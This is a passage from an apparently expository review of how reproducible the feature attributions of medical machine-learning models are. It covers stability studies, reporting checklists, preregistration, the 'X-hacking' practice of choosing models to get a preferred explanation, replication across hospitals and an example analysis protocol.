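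Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* that deep learning consistently locates the brain regions that matter for a task. Their main tasks were to predict age and sex from the scans of 12,314 people, whom they randomly divided 20 times into groups for training, validation and testing. The largest training groups had 10,000 people each, so any two of them shared about 81 percent of their members. Training on such overlapping groups is a milder test than training on people from another hospital. Two explanations can also highlight the same broad region but differ in their details.

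Researchers who build clinical models from tables of patient data sometimes run a similar check. Kang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, used XGBoost and SHAP to predict which of 480 patients with shingles would develop lasting nerve pain. They first removed one variable from every pair with a correlation above 0.8, then retrained the model on each fold of a cross-validation and recalculated the importance of its predictors. Removing correlated variables is reasonable when building a model, but it also removes the pairs most likely to swap ranks, so a stable ranking afterwards would provide little evidence about the dropped variables.

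The studies differ in what they changed between models as well as in what they compared:

| Study | New seeds | New training data | New architecture | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arun and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Heatmaps of the same X-ray |
| Sigut and colleagues | Not separated from data | Yes | Yes | Seven regions of the same eye |
| Arends and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Attributions for the same ECG |
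| Ozer and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Average success in finding a target |
| Abrol and colleagues | Not separated from data | Yes | No | Brain regions |
| Kang and colleagues | Not separated from data | Yes | No | Importance of predictors |

The first three studies compared explanations case by case and found moderate or low agreement. To estimate the variance components in the earlier example, a hospital would also have to train models with several random seeds on each of several patient samples, as Caraker and colleagues did with artificial data.

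### A scan measures a patient, an attribution measures a model

A tumour has a volume whether or not anyone measures it. *Metrology for MRI* describes quantitative scanning as estimating physical parameters, so researchers can ask whether an estimate is biased and whether two scanners agree. An attribution describes a model, and retraining produces a different model. Rerunning the explainer on the same model is therefore most like scanning a patient twice, while explaining a retrained model is more like scanning another patient.

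Sigut and colleagues note in discussing their own results that an eye photograph may contain several areas that each distinguish glaucoma from a healthy eye, and two networks can learn to use different ones. Both heatmaps would then be correct even though they differ, so they caution against treating high agreement between models as proof of a better method. Arun and colleagues also acknowledge that explanations of different models need not match, although they consider some robustness desirable.

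Training variation counts as measurement error only when a researcher uses the model to study patients, for instance to learn which signs indicate glaucoma. In the worked example, the relevant coefficient is 0.55 for that researcher. For an auditor studying the hospital's own model, it is 0.28, or zero if the explainer makes no random draws.

The intraclass correlation also means something different for attributions. For a scan, the variance between patients is the variance in their true tumour volumes. For attributions, a patient's "true value" in the formula is the consensus attribution, which is the average over all the models that training could produce. If every model relied on the metal token in chest X-rays, the intraclass correlation could be close to 1 even though the explanations would be useless as evidence about pneumonia.

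Medical researchers check for this kind of error separately. The European Society of Radiology's *ESR Statement on the Validation of Imaging Biomarkers* requires evidence of a biomarker's accuracy and its clinical relationship as well as its precision. To test accuracy, researchers can scan a phantom, an object whose properties they already know. A hospital can test an explainer in the same way, using a linear model with known weights and a fixed background. A formula gives the Shapley values for that model, so a program that returns anything else has a bias that the hospital can measure.

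Medical scanners can be tested on a phantom, an object whose properties are already known. Nothing equivalent exists for a feature's importance in the learning task as a whole. If a hospital's data contains the same measurement in two columns, even a researcher who knows the outcome rule perfectly can't tell from that rule how much credit each column deserves. The researcher has to choose which quantity an explainer should measure before testing whether it recovers the right answer.

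## Reporting, preregistration and replication rules from medicine

A hospital can repeat measurements to see how much its explanations vary, but readers of a published explanation know only what the researchers chose to report. Medicine also has rules for published research. Researchers follow checklists when they write up a study, trial teams register their plans before they see any results, and other groups repeat important studies on new patients.

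### Complete reporting

TRIPOD, a 22-item checklist for reporting studies of medical prediction models, appeared in 2015. According to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, reviews had repeatedly found that such studies left out key information, such as the target population or the content of the model itself. Other researchers struggled to test or use the models, and much of the work was wasted.

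Published studies can omit details as basic as how patients were selected. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes a review of 28 studies that predicted deaths from the same intensive-care database. The reviewers tried to reconstruct each study's patient group from its published description. For more than half of the studies, their patient count differed from the reported one by over 25 percent. An attribution would be just as hard to reconstruct, because the choice of patients affects both the trained model and the background data.

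*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the TRIPOD checklist for machine learning. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, examined it together with SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, which cover the protocols and reports of clinical trials that involve AI. They found items on where the data came from, how accurate the system is for subgroups of patients and what expertise its users need, but none on explanation tools. By their reading, researchers could comply with TRIPOD+AI and still publish a SHAP ranking without describing the background data or how many times they had trained the model.

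*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist specifically for explanations in clinical decision support. The checklist has 14 items, according to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*. Its developers consider it a first step that needs testing in clinics before anyone adopts it as a reporting standard.

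Researchers can interpret such a checklist loosely. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood sugar prediction in diabetes, names reproducibility as one of CLIX-M's principles. The researchers considered it satisfied partly because they applied the same explanation methods in every fold of a cross-validation. That makes the procedure consistent, but the most important feature could still have differed in every fold.

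The ten-item checklist from Sarpong and Commey is much more specific about explainer settings, though it has gaps of its own:

| What a reader needs to know | What the checklist covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Background data | The reference distribution and the number of samples | Access to the cases themselves |
| Explainer settings | How the explainer treats absent features, its sampling strategy and its budget | The software version |
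| Explainer seed | Seeds and variance estimates, "where feasible" | A firm requirement |
| Training seed | Nothing | The seeds and the number of training runs |
| Stability | At least one metric | A test that retrains the model |

The stability metrics they suggest mostly measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, not whether it stays similar when the model is retrained.

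One of the checklist's own examples, a report on a credit model that a lender explains with TreeSHAP, illustrates the gaps. The report states that there is no sampling error because the computation is exact, but the background consists of 1,000 cases sampled from the training data, and another sample would give slightly different values. The report includes a faithfulness score but no stability score, although the checklist calls for both. It also notes a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, but nothing in the checklist would prompt the lender to retrain the model and see whether the two features swap places in the importance ranking.

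Sarpong and Commey list uncertainty from training as an open problem. Researchers would cover most of what is missing by also reporting how the explanation changed across a stated number of training runs, and how many models and explainers they tried before choosing the ones they published.

Most of these rules take little work to follow. *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) provides software for explaining models of electrocardiograms (ECGs). The software manages the seeds and settings so that a researcher can regenerate an explanation under identical conditions. Retraining a model takes more work. Background data raise a privacy problem because the cases are real patients' records, so a hospital may be able to publish only its rule for choosing the cases.

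A team can document every seed and setting and still mislead readers by leaving out some of the attribution methods it ran. Jang and Jo applied six methods to one ECG and reported all six. Four highlighted the same part of the heartbeat, while Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++ highlighted other parts. Publishing only the four that agreed would have given readers a false impression of agreement.

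### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Trial teams can mislead readers in the same way. If a drug does nothing and a team tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance ($1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$) that at least one will look significant. A team that publishes only that outcome will make the drug seem to work. Preregistration, which means depositing the study protocol before doing the study, lets readers compare the plan with the publication and see what is missing.

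A team looking for a particular explanation has similar opportunities. If a share $q$ of acceptable models gives the explanation it wants, then training $m$ models independently will produce at least one with probability

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

In the hospital example, blood pressure ranked first for 40 percent of seeds, so someone who wanted that result would have a 92 percent chance of getting it within five seeds. If only 5 percent of models gave the desired explanation, trying 45 models would give a 90 percent chance of finding one. They could also get more attempts by switching to another explainer, background dataset or type of model, all without recruiting new patients.

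The comparison with trials is imperfect because a false positive is wrong about the drug, whereas a hand-picked explanation may be perfectly faithful to the model it describes. The explanation misleads readers when they assume that the model is typical.

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, named this practice and tested how easy it is. They trained a random forest with default settings on each of 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, and identified its most important feature by average absolute SHAP value. They then spent one hour per dataset running an AutoML program, which automatically tries different model types, settings and ways of preparing the data. They looked for models that were more accurate than the random forest and in which the forest's most important feature had dropped out of the top three.

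For about a third of the datasets, they found no such model. For roughly another third, the random forest's ranking was the unusual one, because almost every more accurate model ranked the feature lower. In those cases, an honest analyst who chose a more accurate model would usually get a different explanation without searching for one.

The direction of an effect could change too. In data on heart disease, the baseline model and many alternatives showed either a positive linear relationship between height and its SHAP values or none. Several models more accurate than the baseline showed a negative one. An analyst could have published one of these as evidence that being tall protects against heart disease.

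Sharma and colleagues also built a search that minimized a feature's SHAP values while maximizing accuracy. For 15 of the 23 datasets, it found an acceptable model within an hour whose top three features did not include the original leading feature. The median time for these 15 was 47 seconds, and the shortest was 3 seconds. They describe the directed search as ten times faster than the ordinary AutoML run, but they compare its time to first success with the full hour of the ordinary run, which may also have found its first suitable model early. Times of a few seconds suggest that such models were common, so they are weak evidence that the search method was effective.

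The SHAP values came from only 50 background cases and 100 explained cases, so sampling error probably accounts for some of the changes in rank. For 20 of the 92 features the researchers targeted, the search found no acceptable model, which they interpret as resistance to X-hacking. But a model had to be at least as accurate as the random forest to be acceptable, so the search may never have matched the forest's accuracy in those cases.

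In simulations, features were easier to manipulate when other features carried the same information. The paper also states that manipulation is impossible without changing accuracy if all the features are independent. The two point-scoring alarm models described earlier are a counterexample, because they always raise the same alarms but their scores have different attributions even when the signs are independent.

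Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has published a hacked explanation. To detect one, they suggest that a reviewer with access to the data run many plausible analyses and plot the distribution of the resulting explanations. A published value far in the tail would be suspicious. This check would catch extreme cases, but it wouldn't catch the hospital team that kept trying seeds until blood pressure ranked first, because 40 percent of honest analyses give the same result.

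Preregistration could deter that team, provided the plan covers the choices that affect the explanation. McDermott, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research*, doubt that the rules used in epidemiology would work unchanged, because developing a model takes much trial and error and many groups reuse the same datasets. They suggest regularly releasing new data or rotating the official training-test split.

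A hospital can avoid part of this difficulty by preregistering only the explanation analysis. Its engineers can experiment freely until they have chosen a model type and settings based on accuracy. Then, before anyone computes an attribution, they write down the claim they will test, the explainer, the rule for choosing background data, the number of training runs and the result that would count against the claim. They can still try other explainers later if they label those results as exploratory.

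The plan has to include repeated training, because with only one registered random seed, chance would still determine whether age or blood pressure ranked first. Registration also can't prove that nobody looked at the explanations beforehand, especially when the data are already public. Data from patients admitted after the registration date would provide stronger evidence.

### Replication at a second hospital

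Even a carefully planned study can produce a result that depends on one hospital's patients, equipment or record-keeping, and medicine uses replication to guard against this. Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020) recommend in *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care* that before a hospital uses a model, researchers at least reproduce it from the original data and code, and ideally replicate the results on new data.

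To see how often published work allows either, McDermott and colleagues read 511 machine-learning papers from conferences held between 2017 and 2019:

| Share of papers that | Health | Language processing | Computer vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used public data | About 55% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Released their code | About 21% | About 48% | About 39% |
| Reported how much results varied | About 44% | 32% | 21% |
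| Used more than one dataset | About 23% | About 58% | About 80% |

At most 21 percent of the health papers provided both code and data, and McDermott and colleagues point out that published code doesn't always run or give the reported results. Health papers reported variation in their results more often than papers in the other fields. The 23 percent that used more than one dataset probably overstates how many tested at other hospitals, because two datasets can come from the same institution. The papers are at least seven years old, and the counts concern results in general rather than explanations.

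Replicating an explanation is harder than replicating an accuracy score, because attributions depend on the patients even when the model doesn't change. Suppose a linear model adds 0.5 percentage points of risk per year of age and 0.2 points for every unit that blood pressure falls. If a feature is normally distributed and the background has the same average as the patients, its average absolute SHAP value is

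$$|w|\,\sigma\,\sqrt{2/\pi},$$

where $w$ is the weight and $\sigma$ the feature's standard deviation. At the first hospital, age has a standard deviation of 12 years and blood pressure one of 20 units, so their importances are 4.8 and 3.2 points. A second hospital treats mostly elderly patients, and age there has a standard deviation of only 6 years. Its importance falls to 2.4 points, and blood pressure takes first place although the two hospitals use exactly the same model.

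Whether this is a failed replication depends on what the first hospital claimed. The result contradicts "age is the most important predictor for heart attack patients", but not "each extra year adds half a point of risk". The first hospital should therefore state which claim it is making before the second hospital begins the replication.

The second hospital can find the source of a difference by changing one thing at a time. It first runs the original models on its own patients with the original background data, or with a summary of that data if the records can't leave the first hospital. It then switches to its own background data, and finally trains new models on its own patients using the original training procedure. If the ranking changes only at the last step, the new models have learned something different. If the claim is about the disease rather than one type of model, the hospital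 should also try another type.

A single new model isn't enough. In the earlier example where 31 percent of individual models reversed the average order, a second hospital that trained one model would contradict a correct claim almost a third of the time. It needs enough models and patient samples to calculate an interval for the average gap, and a smallest gap that matters. If that is 0.5 points, the possible results look like this:

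| 95% interval for age minus blood pressure | Verdict on the claim that age leads |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 2.6 points | Replicated |
| −0.7 to 1.5 points | Inconclusive |
| −0.3 to 0.3 points | Failed, because the two are practically tied |
| −2.4 to −0.6 points | Failed, because the order is reversed |

An explanation of one model's prediction for one patient has nothing to replicate, so an auditor can only rerun the explainer on that model.

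Privacy laws are less of an obstacle to replication than to reproduction. Beam and colleagues point out that replication doesn't require the original data, so the second hospital can run the code on its own records and publish only the importances. Since reproduction does require the data, they suggest giving reviewers access through a private network under a data use agreement. McDermott and colleagues suggest using synthetic patient data, which lets outsiders check that the code runs but not that the published ranking is right. Sharing the trained model also carries a risk, because attackers can sometimes recover training data from it, as Colliot and colleagues note.

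### Whether trials make explanations unnecessary

Some medical researchers would rather test whether AI systems work than try to make their explanations reproducible. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands if trials show that they work, and the same standard could apply to AI. Beam and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was little evidence that machine learning improved patients' outcomes, and that randomized trials were probably the only way to get such evidence.

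Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, accept that explanations can't replace trials but argue that hospitals can use both. Trials are slow and expensive, their participants often differ from ordinary patients, and their results can go out of date. Explanations can help developers reject a bad model before it reaches a trial. Cinà and colleagues write that most models are rejected before that point, though they give no figures.

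Reproducibility matters more if developers do use explanations this way. A team that considered age the only plausible leading factor would reject 40 percent of the hospital's equally accurate models because of their random seeds.

It is also unclear how much explanations help doctors. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a review of ten studies. Five found that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower it. Increased trust doesn't show that doctors make better decisions, since an arbitrary explanation could also increase it. A trial could test the effect on decisions directly by randomly assigning doctors to see predictions with or without explanations. But the result might not hold after retraining if the new model gave the same predictions for different reasons.

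### Ratti and Zuchowski's analogy

Ratti and Zuchowski defend the comparison with medicine in more detail. They build on the philosopher London's 2019 argument that drugs and machine-learning models raise similar difficulties, because both rest more on observed associations than on theory and nobody fully understands how they work. These similarities don't guarantee that medicine's methods will work for models, and Ratti and Zuchowski don't claim they do. They call the comparison a "generative analogy", meaning that it suggests a research strategy and is worth keeping if the strategy proves fruitful. They cite the physicist George Gamow's treatment of DNA as a code-breaking problem as a successful analogy of this kind, and Lord Kelvin's theory of atoms as vortices as an unsuccessful one.

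One proposal is to borrow more from medicine than the randomized trial. A drug works only at certain doses, in certain patients and for certain outcomes, so clinical research has to discover these conditions as well as test the drug. Similar documentation for a machine-learning system would cover the conditions in which developers built it, its measured performance and its intended purpose. Another hospital could then judge whether its own conditions are close enough to the documented ones.

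An explanation that reports only "age ranks first" is incomplete in the same way as the claim "this drug works", because it leaves out the patients, the background data, the type of model and how often the ranking held when the model was retrained.

Ratti and Zuchowski also conclude that transparency is redundant because good documentation can manage the risks of an opaque system. One of their own examples counts against this. A 2020 study claimed to detect cancer from traces of microbes with 95 to 100 percent accuracy, but other scientists later showed that errors in the data invalidated the findings. One warning sign was that many of the microbes the system picked out had no known connection to human disease, and some had never been found in humans. Noticing this required knowing which features the system had picked out.

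They do give explanation tools the limited role of exposing shortcuts, such as reliance on irrelevant pixels. An explanation that looks sensible is not evidence that the system works. Even this role requires some reproducibility. If an explainer reveals a shortcut in 60 percent of runs, a single run has a 40 percent chance of missing it, while five independent runs have only about a 1 percent chance of all missing it. The developers should examine each run separately, because an average could hide a warning that appears in only a few.

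The analogy between drugs and models is weakest for retraining. Every batch of a drug should contain the same molecule, but each training run can produce a different model, so a trial of one trained model is weaker evidence about its successor than a trial of one batch is about the next. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss systems that developers retrain on new data, but not random differences between runs on the same data. Their framework would need to include those differences before it could support claims about explanations. It also lists reasons for confidence without measuring how much each one adds, and nobody has yet shown that developers who follow it build more reliable systems.

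Medical researchers don't always follow their field's rules. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* finds that reporting in oncology still needs improvement despite TRIPOD. Colliot and colleagues cite a study in which many researchers who had promised to share their data on request failed to do so. These failures are a reason to keep the rules and check compliance. For instance, a journal could have a reviewer rerun one explanation from the submitted code before accepting a paper.

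### An example protocol

The protocol below is for the hospital's heart attack model, assuming a small neural network with 20 features. It trains the model on 20 bootstrap samples of patients with five seeds each, so that the result reflects variation from both the patient sample and the seed. The standard deviation of the 20 sample averages serves as the standard error, and 2.09 is the multiplier for a 95 percent interval with 20 samples.

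The explanations require about 4.2 billion predictions, which take 70 minutes at a million per second. Training 100 networks at a minute each takes another hour and 40 minutes. Staff time to prepare the data and the plan would probably cost more than the computing.

| Item | What the hospital decides before computing any attribution |
|---|---|
| Claim | On average over retrained models, age is more important than blood pressure for the predicted 30-day risk, by more than 0.5 percentage points. |
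| Patients | Include all heart attack admissions from 2021 to 2025. List every exclusion and the number of patients it removes. |
| Patients to explain | Choose 200 at random and keep them out of training. |
| Model | Use the network and settings already chosen for accuracy, with no further tuning. |
| Training | Train 100 models, five seeds on each of 20 bootstrap samples. Discard only runs that crash, and report how many did. |
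| Explainer | Use marginal Kernel SHAP on the predicted probability, with 2,088 coalitions and all 20 features kept. Record the software version and seeds. |
| Background | Draw 100 training patients at random, with a new draw for each model. |
| Software check | Confirm that the program returns the known SHAP values of a linear model. |
| Analysis | Average the gap between the two importances over the five seeds in each bootstrap sample. The interval is the mean of the 20 averages ± 2.09 standard deviations. |
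| Verdict | The claim holds if the whole interval is above 0.5 points and fails if it is all below. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Also report the share of single models that put age ahead. |
| Explanations for doctors | Explain the deployed model ten times with new backgrounds. Name a leading factor only if it comes first at least nine times. A factor that leads in 60 percent of runs would pass about 5 percent of the time. |
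| Release | Publish the code, the seeds and the importances from all 100 models. Keep patient records on a secure network where reviewers can run the code. |
| Replication | A second hospital repeats the analysis on its own patients and applies the same verdict rule. It reports results with both hospitals' background data. |
| Changes | Date and explain every departure from the plan. Label any additional model or explainer as exploratory. |
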